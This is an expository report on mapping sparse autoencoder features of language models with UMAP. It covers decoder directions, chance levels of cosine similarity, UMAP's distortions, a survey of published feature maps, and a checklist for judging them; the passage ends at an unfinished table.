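# Global maps of sparse autoencoder features in language models

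## Sparse autoencoder features as points in space

A global map of sparse autoencoder features is a picture, usually two-dimensional, of the units that a small auxiliary network has learned from one layer of a language model. Each dot is one unit, or "feature". One feature fires on Arabic script, another on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and related features tend to appear near each other. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) presents such a map with 16,384 dots, made using UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep near neighbours close together when it reduces a space to fewer dimensions. Many of the dots represent features for programming and code. To judge a map like this, readers need to know what a dot represents and how close two dots would be by chance.

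### Activations and the autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. A list of $d$ numbers is also a point in $d$-dimensional space, so ordinary geometry applies to activations, with many more axes. Most maps start from the residual stream, the list for each token to which every layer adds its output. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this list has 2,304 entries. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a smaller list, the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer language model.

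Single neurons are poor units for a map, because many of them respond to unrelated things. One neuron in that small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder replaces the neurons with a much larger set of units, of which only a few are active at a time. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, an encoder first turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into feature activations $\mathbf{f}$, and a decoder then rebuilds the activation from them:

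$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the two $\mathbf{b}$ terms are fixed offsets. Row $i$ of $W_e$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$. The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly it fires. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

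$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The squared term penalizes reconstruction error and the other term penalizes feature activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them. Every $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the $f_i$ and lengthening the $\mathbf{d}_i$ to match. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead prevented this by multiplying each feature's penalty by the length of its decoder vector, and they rescaled the vectors to length 1 afterwards.

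A toy case with two dimensions, three features and no offsets shows the parts at work.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Encoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −4/3) |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 5/3) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

For the activation (1.6, 1.2), the encoder multiplies it entry by entry with each encoder vector and adds up the results. A gets 1.6 − 1.6 = 0, B gets 2, and C gets −1.6, which ReLU turns into 0. Only B fires, and the decoder returns 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2). The reconstruction is perfect, so with $\lambda$ = 0.1 the loss is just the sparsity penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A dictionary holding only the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), could also rebuild the activation perfectly, but its loss would be 0.1 × (1.6 + 1.2) = 0.28. Giving a frequent combination its own direction therefore reduces the penalty.

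Real dictionaries are far bigger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 of those features fired on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Even a complete map of those features would therefore leave out up to 35% of the variance.

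Much of the mapping literature calls each unit that a sparse autoencoder learns a "feature", and so does this report. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) instead calls the unit a "latent" and keeps "feature" for a property of the model that the unit may or may not capture. The distinction still matters. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a plain circle and found that each unit fired on its own arc. A map of twenty-four such units would show twenty-four points, although the data contain only one circle.

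### Why maps plot the decoder direction

Each feature has two vectors in activation space, an encoder vector and a decoder vector. Maps could plot either, but they usually plot the decoder vector because it gives the feature's contribution to the activation. The decoder vectors all have length 1, or researchers rescale them to it, so the features lie on the surface of a sphere and differ only in direction.

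The encoder vector has a different purpose, which is to detect its own feature while ignoring similar ones. If the encoder in the toy case reused the decoder directions, then on the activation (1.6, 1.2), B would still get 2, but A would now get 1.6 because A and B point in similar directions. The reconstruction would be (3.2, 1.2), with a squared error of 2.56. To avoid this, A's encoder vector has to be tilted away from B's direction. In the table, the decoder directions of A and B are 37 degrees apart, while their encoder vectors are 143 degrees apart.

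The encoder vectors of trained autoencoders tilt less than that, partly because a negative offset can also suppress weak false activations, but they still tilt. Bricken and colleagues examined three features that fire on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The features had similar decoder directions, and their encoder vectors were also similar but further apart. In a replication on another one-layer model, published alongside the paper, Neel Nanda compared the encoder and decoder vectors of the same feature and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. A map of encoder vectors would therefore put extra distance between some features because they are related. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which applied the method to numerical summaries of scientific abstracts, gives a similar reason for comparing decoder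 weights.

Comparing decoder directions requires only the autoencoder's weights, whereas comparing when features fire requires running a lot of text through the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tested whether the first measure tracks the second, using dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features trained on the small model GPT-2. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the two measures agreed well, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87 (1 would be perfect agreement). This supports reading close neighbours on a map as features that fire on similar text, but it provides little evidence about the much larger number of pairs that are further apart.

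A decoder direction also doesn't show whether its feature ever fires, because that depends on the encoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an autoencoder can learn a geometrically correct decoder direction while the matching encoder entry is almost never selected. Large dictionaries have many silent features. In the 34-million-feature dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, roughly 65% of features did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Each of these still has a decoder direction, so it would appear on the map unless someone removed it.

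### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The usual measure of closeness between two features is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their directions:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, the denominator is 1, so the cosine is just their dot product. In the toy case, the cosine is 0.8 between A and B and −1 between A and C. The squared straight-line distance between two points on the unit sphere is $2 - 2\cos$, so ranking neighbours by cosine gives the same order as ranking them by distance.

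Whether a cosine of 0.3 is high depends on the number of dimensions. If we rotate the space so that a fixed direction lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random direction is the first coordinate of the random unit vector. That vector's $d$ squared coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the cosine has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$ around a mean of zero. For large $d$, the cosine's distribution is close to a bell curve. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved more generally that nearly all pairs of random directions come close to a right angle as the dimension grows.

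Maps, however, depend on nearest neighbours. In a set of 16,384 random directions, each direction is compared with 16,383 others to find its nearest neighbour. The largest of that many draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. In 2,304 dimensions, one standard deviation of the cosine is 0.021, so the nearest neighbour typically has a cosine of about 0.08. The closest pair in the whole set has a somewhat higher cosine, because it is the closest of about 134 million pairs.

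| Dimensions | Random directions | Typical size of a cosine | Typical nearest neighbour | Closest pair of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4,096 | 0.044 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Even a loose similarity between features is very unlikely to arise by chance. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees, but in 2,304 dimensions it is more than 14 standard deviations from zero, the average for random directions. In the GPT-2 comparison, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* shows a feature from the larger dictionary that had no close match in the smaller one. Its nearest neighbours there still had cosines of around 0.3, while chance would give about 0.11 in GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream.

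Random directions on a sphere are a weak baseline because every direction is equally likely, whereas a real model's activations may heavily favour some directions. If so, a dictionary fitted to those activations could have features that lie close together without any of the meaningful organisation that people infer from a map.

### Superposition and the evenly spaced picture

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, so some feature directions must overlap in a dictionary with more features than dimensions. The usual justification for such dictionaries is that the language model itself represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

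Sparsity makes superposition workable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. If only one feature is present, its sign identifies it, and a ReLU decoder recovers it exactly. The features are lost only when both are present, because they cancel. If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, and the decoder recovers a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 99% at $p$ = 1%. A linear decoder recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

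The same method works with three features in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart, as long as only one is active at a time. If all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one where none is active.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress many artificial features into a few dimensions. When the features were equally important, equally rare and independent of one another, the networks arranged them in regular shapes: opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, and a regular pentagon for five features in a plane. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons that repel each other settle on a sphere. Interference between features acts like the repulsion between electrons.

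Carried over to language models, this suggested features spread roughly evenly in all directions. The picture makes a prediction about neighbours. Directions that repel should have nearest neighbours further away than random directions do, so in the case of 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions their cosines should fall below 0.08. How far below has a limit. The Welch bound, a result from the 1970s that Shi and colleagues review, gives the smallest possible value for the worst overlap among $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions:

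$$\max_{i\neq j}|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

Here that comes to about 0.019 (the bound counts opposite directions as overlap too). The features therefore have plenty of room to spread out, and a map of features arranged like this would have no dense regions.

In a real but very small language model, Bricken and colleagues found instead that related features clumped together. The base64 features had small angles between them, as did a group for Arabic script, and many other features formed tight clusters for specific contexts. Bricken and colleagues called the earlier idea the "isotropic superposition model" and concluded that it had missed something crucial. Elhage and colleagues had already seen features that fire together settle side by side in toy models when space was short, and they expected real networks to be less uniform than their main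 experiments. Why features clump is still under study. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trace clusters to features that are active together, whereas Bricken and colleagues suspected that similar effects on the model's output mattered more.

Maps of features are worth drawing because the features clump, and research since 2023 has tried to answer three questions about this structure. The first is whether the maps show regions, regular shapes or an overall form, beyond related features lying close together. The second is how the structure changes as the dictionary grows. For example, a single base64 feature in a dictionary of 512 features became three at 4,096 and many more at 16,384. The third is how much of the structure remains when researchers retrain the autoencoder from another random start, shuffle the directions, or replace the language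 model with one that has random weights.

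## How UMAP lays features out on a plane

Each decoder direction in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates, which a flat map reduces to two. Most published feature maps do this with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), a general-purpose algorithm that McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced in *UMAP*. Biologists use it heavily to plot single cells by their gene activity, and most studies of its faults come from biology.

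UMAP first builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points on the plane so that linked points end up close together. The second step doesn't use the original coordinates, so a map can show only the information about the decoder directions that the links preserve.

### From cosines to weighted links

The setting n_neighbors, or $k$, fixes how many neighbours each feature gets. For feature $i$, UMAP finds the $k$ features with the smallest cosine distance, $\delta_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$, and gives each link a weight:

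$$w_{i\to j} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\ \delta_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right), \qquad \sum_j w_{i\to j} = \log_2 k$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance from feature $i$ to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. Each feature has its own scale $\sigma_i$, and the software searches for the value that makes the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$. McInnes and colleagues chose that total by experiment.

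For a feature A with $k$ = 4, the weights must add up to 2. If its four neighbours have cosines of 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, the search gives $\sigma$ = 0.164.

| Neighbour of A | Cosine | Distance | Distance beyond the nearest | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Suppose another feature, Z, has four nearest neighbours with cosines of 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09. These are barely above 0.08, the chance level in 2,304 dimensions, so Z is hardly related to any other feature. After subtracting the distance to the nearest neighbour, the four distances are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, a tenth of A's. The search therefore finds a scale that is also a tenth of A's, which gives Z the same weights as A: 1.00, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. From this point on, UMAP treats Z's barely related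 neighbours the same way as A's closely related ones.

UMAP does this by design. It assumes that the points are spread evenly over some underlying surface, and it rescales local distances until that is roughly true. This helps when the points are sampled unevenly for uninteresting reasons. For decoder directions, though, it removes the one number a reader could use to judge whether a neighbourhood is tighter than expected by chance.

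Each weight so far goes from one feature to another, and the weight in the opposite direction may be different. UMAP combines the two weights, $a$ and $b$, into one with the rule $\mu = a + b - ab$. If $a$ and $b$ were the probabilities of two independent links, $\mu$ would be the probability that at least one of them exists. The weight from A to D is 0.30. If the weight from D to A is 0.54, the merged link has a weight of 0.30 + 0.54 − 0.16 = 0.68. The weight from A to E is 0.16, and the merged link keeps that weight if A isn't among E's own four neighbours.

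### Attraction and repulsion

On the plane, UMAP uses a different formula for similarity. Two dots at distance $r$ have the similarity

$$\nu = \frac{1}{1 + a\,r^{2b}}$$

The setting min_dist determines $a$ and $b$, which the software fits so that the similarity stays near 1 up to that distance and then falls off roughly as $\exp(-(r - \text{min\_dist}))$. With min_dist at 0.05, a layout that matched the weights in the table would put B within 0.05 units of A, and C, D and E about 0.7, 1.3 and 1.9 units away from A.

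The aim, as McInnes and colleagues state it, is to make the similarities $\nu$ on the plane match the weights $\mu$ in the graph. Leaving out constants, the layout should minimise

$$-\sum_{i<j} \Big[\mu_{ij}\log \nu_{ij} + (1-\mu_{ij})\log(1-\nu_{ij})\Big]$$

The first term pulls linked dots together, and the second pushes apart dots that have a weak link or none. The dots usually start from a spectral layout, a rough arrangement computed from the whole graph. The software then goes through the links many times. On each pass, it picks each link with a probability equal to its weight and pulls the two linked dots together. After each pull, it pushes one of the two away from a few dots drawn at random, five by default. The steps shrink until the layout settles. Because of the random draws, two runs on the same data give different maps.

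Drawing a few random dots is much cheaper than computing the push between every pair, but it also changes what the algorithm optimises. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) worked out the average effect in *On UMAP's true loss function*. In the formula above, an unlinked pair repels with a weight of $1-\mu$ = 1. In the software, the repulsive weight is instead about

$$\frac{(s_i+s_j)\,m}{2n}$$

where $s_i$ is the sum of feature $i$'s merged weights (typically close to $\log_2 k$), $m$ is the number of random dots per pull, and $n$ is the number of points. For 4,608 features with $k$ = 15 and $m$ = 5, this comes to about 0.004, so the repulsion is more than 200 times weaker than the published formula implies.

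Because the repulsion is so weak, even a weak link pulls two points close together. Damrich and Hamprecht show that the target similarity for each pair is $\mu$ divided by the sum of $\mu$ and the repulsive weight. When the repulsive weight is 0.004, the target is 0.996 for a link with a weight of 1 and 0.97 for a link with a weight of 0.16. All four of A's neighbours would then ideally sit within 0.1 units of it, instead of spreading out to 1.9. UMAP in effect keeps the list of neighbours and discards most of the information about how near each one is.

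Damrich and Hamprecht tested how much UMAP's neighbour weights matter on cells from the worm *C. elegans*. They reversed the weights, so that the furthest of 30 neighbours got the highest weight, and the map looked much the same, if anything more compact. They conjecture that the balance between attraction and repulsion makes UMAP's pictures useful. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) supports them in one respect, by showing that the published formula, applied as written, produces too much repulsion in practice. On a feature map, then, two adjacent dots probably share entries in their nearest-neighbour lists, but their cosine similarity could be 0.7 or 0.1.

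### The settings, and the 2023 maps

A small n_neighbors shows fine detail but tends to break the map into many pieces, while a large value shows broad structure and averages the detail away. Small values can also make sampling noise look like structure, as McInnes and colleagues show with points drawn at random from a solid cube. They regard min_dist as essentially aesthetic. Low values pack related dots into tight clumps, and higher values spread them out so that a reader can tell them apart.

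The n_neighbors setting also affects which families of features can become islands. If a dictionary has three features for base64 and n_neighbors is 15, most of each feature's neighbors must come from outside the family, and those links hold the family to the rest of the map. In a family of thirty similar features, every feature's neighbors can all come from within the family, leaving few links to the rest of the map. Whether a topic appears as an island therefore depends partly on how many features the dictionary has for it.

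Bricken and colleagues published the main settings for their two maps, which represent each feature by its decoder column, a vector with 512 entries. The first map embeds the dictionaries of 512 and 4,096 features together, 4,608 dots in all, with n_neighbors = 15, cosine as the metric and min_dist = 0.05. The second adds the dictionary of 16,384 features, for a total of 20,992 dots, and lowers min_dist to 0.01. The lower min_dist would make its clumps look tighter than those on the first map even if the feature directions were equally close.

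Embedding the dictionaries jointly puts a broad feature from the small dictionary among the narrower features that cover the same subject matter in the larger ones, which a reader couldn't see on separate maps. But the largest dictionary dominates the layout. On the second map, 78% of the dots come from the dictionary of 16,384 features, so its features tend to fill the neighbour lists of all the others.

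Bricken and colleagues found the clusters that organise the first map by running the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN on a separate ten-dimensional UMAP, made with min_dist = 0.1, rather than on the plane. Ten dimensions leave much more room than two, but the neighbour weights come from the same formula, so A's close neighbours and Z's distant ones still get similar weights.

### Later maps

In their 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues also used a feature's unit-length decoder vector as its direction. Their interactive UMAP lets readers browse the features around chosen ones, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but it doesn't show a whole dictionary. A map of a whole dictionary would have needed silent features filtered out first, because they have decoder directions too. Even in the middle-sized dictionary, about 35% of features were silent, so an unfiltered map would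 contain nearly 1.5 million dots for them.

Later in 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire mapped a larger model, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* shows features learned from chat data in an intermediate layer of the model. The clusters Goodfire picked out include ones for cognitive biases, biomedical knowledge, physics and programming, and a large one for the sounds and letters in words. Goodfire had removed about 3.5% of the features, which were either dead or ones it judged harmful, and a reader can't see where they are missing from the map. By February 2026, the company had deprecated the demo and programming interface that went with the map.

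Goodfire's map has isolated dots and small islands away from the main mass. Many of them represent formatting tokens or text that recurs in every chat, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date. Goodfire suggests two explanations. First, special tokens produce very large activations, so their features may also have large magnitudes and lie far from the others. This explanation requires a distance metric that depends on vector length. Cosine distance, used in the 2023 recipe, ignores length, and Goodfire doesn't state which metric it used. Second, the autoencoder and the model may have memorised this text because it repeats so often, which would change how they represent it. That could alter the directions of the feature vectors, but Goodfire presents memorisation only as a possibility.

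Google's October 2025 map, by Hussein and colleagues, covers 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. The colours come from hierarchical clustering, which merges similar items step by step into larger groups, and a language model named the clusters. Hussein and colleagues think the large code region probably reflects the training data. That reading relies on the number of code features, which UMAP preserves because it neither adds nor removes dots. They don't report the UMAP settings or which vectors UMAP received. The second omission is more serious because a map can represent a feature by its direction or by a piece of text.

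### Maps of directions and maps of labels

Researchers usually name features automatically, by collecting the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and asking a language model to describe what they have in common. Another language model can then turn that description into a vector, called a text embedding, and UMAP can plot these embeddings instead of decoder directions. The two kinds of map look alike, but nearby features on a map of embeddings have similar descriptions, while nearby features on a map of directions add similar vectors to the activation.

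Concept Explorer, which Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) present in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, maps features by their text descriptions and doesn't use their decoder directions. Its 36,864 features come from one layer of SmolLM2, a very small open model. For each feature, Marcílio-Jr and Eler gave GPT5-mini the 16 passages with the strongest activations and asked for a short description beginning with "This neuron captures". They embedded the descriptions and laid them out with HUMAP, a hierarchical version of UMAP that first shows landmark points and lets the user open up the region around each one.

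Such a map partly reflects the labeller's idea of similarity, and here it also seems to reflect the labeller's mistakes. The prompt put double angle brackets around the token on which a feature fired, and several of the descriptions treat the brackets as part of the text. One, for example, describes interface commands "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". In a region of glyphs and markers, Marcílio-Jr and Eler find a group of placeholder markers, with an empty pair of these brackets as the example. Much of this wording probably comes from the prompt, although some of the features may really fire on angle brackets in computer code. Features that share the wording will be placed closer together on the map, whatever their directions.

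A label map groups features with similar descriptions, so it is useful for finding every feature about keyboard shortcuts, for example. But it is weak evidence about the geometry of a language model, because two features can get the same description even when they are at right angles, or different descriptions when they are nearly parallel.

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE Semantic Explorer, a tool that maps features using both their descriptions and their vectors. The user supplies a list of concepts, such as foods and animals, and the tool retrieves features whose descriptions resemble those concepts. It then positions the retrieved features on the map according to their vectors.

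| Map | Features plotted | What determines position |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, first map | 4,608 | Decoder directions |
| Bricken and colleagues, second map | 20,992 | Decoder directions |
| Goodfire | One layer of Llama 3.3 70B, moderated | Not stated |
| Hussein and colleagues | 16,384 | Not stated |
| Yan and colleagues | Matches to a concept list, from about 65,000 per layer | Feature vectors |
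| Marcílio-Jr and Eler | 36,864 | Embeddings of written descriptions |

### What a reader cannot take from the plane

Laying features out on a plane unavoidably distorts some of the distances between them. At most three points on a plane can all be equally far from one another, while in 2,304 dimensions 2,305 points can. Most pairs of feature directions are nearly at right angles, so they are nearly the same distance apart, about 1.4 on the unit sphere. Any flat map has to put some of these pairs close together and others far apart.

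In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) looked for the same problem in cell data. They picked small groups whose cells were all equally near one another, and others whose cells were all equally far apart. UMAP scattered the cells in both kinds of group in the same way, so a viewer could not tell the two kinds apart by looking at the plot.

The gap between two islands does not measure how different their features are. If two groups have no links between them, the optimisation does not use their original distance. Only the weak random push acts between them, and it is the same whether their topics are related or not. Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by their distance from one another, in the full data and on the plane, and the two rankings correlated at 0.4 or less. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (2024) repeats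 earlier warnings against inferring the distances between clusters from such plots.

Island size and density are also unreliable. UMAP uses a separate distance scale for each feature, so it spreads out crowded regions and contracts sparse ones. An island's area therefore depends mostly on how many features it contains, and is a poor guide to how widely their directions vary. Forty features with pairwise cosines around 0.8 can form an island that looks the same as one formed by forty features with cosines around 0.3. The axes have no meaning either, so a feature's height on the map doesn't measure any property.

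Empty space on a UMAP feature map may not mark a boundary between two kinds of concept, though it is easy to read that way. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization*, flattened a three-dimensional model of a mammoth with several algorithms, and UMAP was among those that split connected parts of the animal into separate clusters. UMAP can also distort shapes. Damrich and Hamprecht gave it a ring of points that was already two-dimensional and started the layout from the points' original positions, but the ring's width still shrank almost to a line. A thin line of dots on a feature map may therefore have been a broad band in the original space.

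### How much of the neighbourhood survives

UMAP is designed to keep near neighbours near, so the fairest test is of how well it does that. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest on the plane. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 of their 30 cells. They also built a deliberately absurd method that bends any dataset into the shape of an elephant, and it did about as well as UMAP on two measures of fidelity. They concluded that such plots are counterproductive even for exploring data.

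Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*. They reproduced the elephant result, but pointed out that both measures test how well a plot preserves distances, which UMAP isn't designed to preserve. They then found that UMAP recovered between 15% and 40% of each cell's ten true nearest neighbours on the plane, whereas the elephant recovered less than 5%. Predicting a cell's type from its neighbours on the plane was more than 90% accurate with UMAP and less than 62% accurate with the elephant. So most of the dots next to a given dot in a UMAP plot are not its true nearest neighbours, but they are usually cells of the same type.

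Both sides agree that the plots distort distances, that they shouldn't be used for quantitative analysis, and that any finding should be checked in the full space. They disagree about whether a plot is a good place to get ideas, and on that point Lause and colleagues have the stronger evidence. A recall of 15% is far above the 0.06% expected from choosing ten neighbours at random among 16,384 points.

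It is less clear how far this applies to features. Lause and colleagues repeated their test on simulated cells whose true types they knew, but features have only machine-written labels, and the published feature maps lack a recall figure. Feature directions, which are nearly all at right angles to each other, may also be harder to flatten than cell data. The same practical rule probably applies, so a region full of code features is likely to be real, but the five dots closest to a given feature are unlikely to be its five nearest neighbors in the original space.

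In SAE Semantic Explorer, Yan and colleagues found three Gemma 2 2B features about music albums, two of which are each other's nearest neighbours in the full space. UMAP separated those two on the plane, as one would expect, because it pulls a feature towards its first and fifteenth neighbours with nearly the same strength.

Their remedy is a ball mapper graph, which covers the full-dimensional data with overlapping balls, each centred on a chosen point, and draws each ball as a node. A link joins two nodes if their balls share at least one feature, so links, rather than position on the page, show closeness. The three music features fall into a single node.

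### Does UMAP preserve global structure?

McInnes and colleagues, who introduced UMAP, warn that it puts local distances first and may not be the best choice for someone mainly interested in global structure. They write that it "arguably preserves more of the global structure" than t-SNE, an older algorithm of the same family. It is wrong to say in general that UMAP preserves both local and global structure, though descriptions of it often do, including Marcílio-Jr and Eler's description of the hierarchical version in Concept Explorer.

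The stronger version of the claim spread through biology after a 2019 comparison by Becht and colleagues, in which UMAP preserved large-scale arrangements better than t-SNE and reproduced them more reliably. The comparison had started UMAP from a spectral layout and t-SNE from random positions. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) repeated it with both kinds of start and found that initialization explained the difference.

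| UMAP's starting layout | Correlation of distances before and after, three datasets | Reproducibility, same datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| Random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |

UMAP and t-SNE did about equally badly from a random start and about equally well from an informative one. Kobak and Linderman also ran UMAP on 7,000 points sampled from a slightly noisy circle. It produced a tangled web with several tears from a random start, but a recognisable circle from a spectral start. The optimisation pulls close neighbours together and hardly affects the overall arrangement, so any global order in the final map was mostly there at the start.

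UMAP starts from a spectral layout by default, so a typical feature map probably carries some global information. The correlations of 0.30 to 0.70 indicate how much to expect on cell data. Feature maps may do worse, because the spectral layout depends on links that connect the whole graph. McInnes and colleagues note that small values of n_neighbors tend to break the graph into separate components, and that the starting layout then needs care. This could happen in a dictionary with many tight families, where the relative positions of islands would carry the least information. Seeing code opposite poetry on a map is not by itself a reason to believe that the model represents them as opposites.

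### Checks for a feature map

A 2025 review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, says that the large and fragmented literature on these methods has left practitioners without clear guidance, and tries to supply a list of best practices. For maps of sparse autoencoder features, the results above suggest that a careful author would report at least the following:

- What the dots are: decoder directions, encoder vectors or embedded descriptions, and whether the map includes features that never fire.
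- The metric, n_neighbors, min_dist and the starting layout. Bricken and colleagues give all of these except the starting layout.
- Neighbour recall, meaning the share of each feature's true nearest neighbours that are also its nearest on the plane.
- Whether the regions of interest reappear with other random seeds and other values of n_neighbors.
- A map of random directions with the same settings, since UMAP can find patterns in noise, much as people see constellations among the stars.
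- For any claim about a group or a gap, the cosines within and between the groups in the full space.

Software can help with some of this. The scDEED method flags points whose placement on the plane is dubious and helps users choose the settings. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) describes a package that shows where a map has stretched or compressed the data. Both were built for data on cells, but the distortions they detect are not specific to biology. The last check on the list uses the decoder weights alone, and it is the only one that can settle whether a cluster on the plane is also a cluster among the directions.

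## Neighbourhoods and clusters in the full space

Researchers can avoid the distortions of a flat map by comparing decoder directions in the original space. The simplest way is to list the features with the highest cosine similarity to a chosen feature. Clustering sorts the whole dictionary into groups without starting from any one feature.

### Neighbour lists in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues examined three neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet, using all three of their dictionaries. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they found features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features further away were for places in the same part of the United States, such as Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County. Those further still were for other tourist attractions outside the country, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye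 in Scotland.

The features near an immunology feature formed several distinct groups, including ones for weakened immune systems, particular diseases such as colds and flu, antibodies, and vaccines. A group for legal and social immunity was far from the rest. This suggests that a neighbourhood can reflect a shared word or abstract idea as well as a shared subject. In the third tour, the features around one for inner conflict did not form clean groups, although those for balancing trade-offs were closer to those for opposing principles than to those for guilt and reluctance.

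Templeton and colleagues concluded that distance between decoder directions roughly matches how related the concepts are. The tours make that plausible, but they are three chosen examples from dictionaries with about 39 million features in total. Templeton and colleagues didn't count the unrelated neighbours, so the tours give no error rate. The groups within each neighbourhood are weaker evidence than the neighbourhood itself, because Templeton and colleagues describe the groups by their positions in a two-dimensional figure.

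### How well cosine predicts meaning

A much larger test supports the general trend. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared 95,206 pairs of features from 136 autoencoders, trained on models from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 2B. On average, features with closer decoder directions had more similar machine-written descriptions, as measured by text embeddings. The correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 autoencoders, and the rank correlation across all pairs was 0.42.

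A rank correlation of 0.42 is moderate. If the two measures followed a joint normal distribution, then for two feature pairs picked at random, the pair with the closer directions would also have the more similar descriptions about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The descriptions probably lower the correlation somewhat, because they are an imperfect record of what the features respond to.

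The relationship between features' directions and their descriptions is clearer at the extremes. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability research should prioritise features that recur across training runs, reports GPT-4.1's ratings of matched features from separately trained autoencoders. Pairs with very similar directions had nearly identical descriptions, and pairs with dissimilar directions had largely unrelated ones.

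An average like this can hide very poor individual neighbourhoods. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) lists neighbours of six features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, once by decoder direction and once by description. Four of the six appear here, with shortened labels.

| Feature | Neighbours by decoder direction | Neighbours by description |
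|---|---|---|
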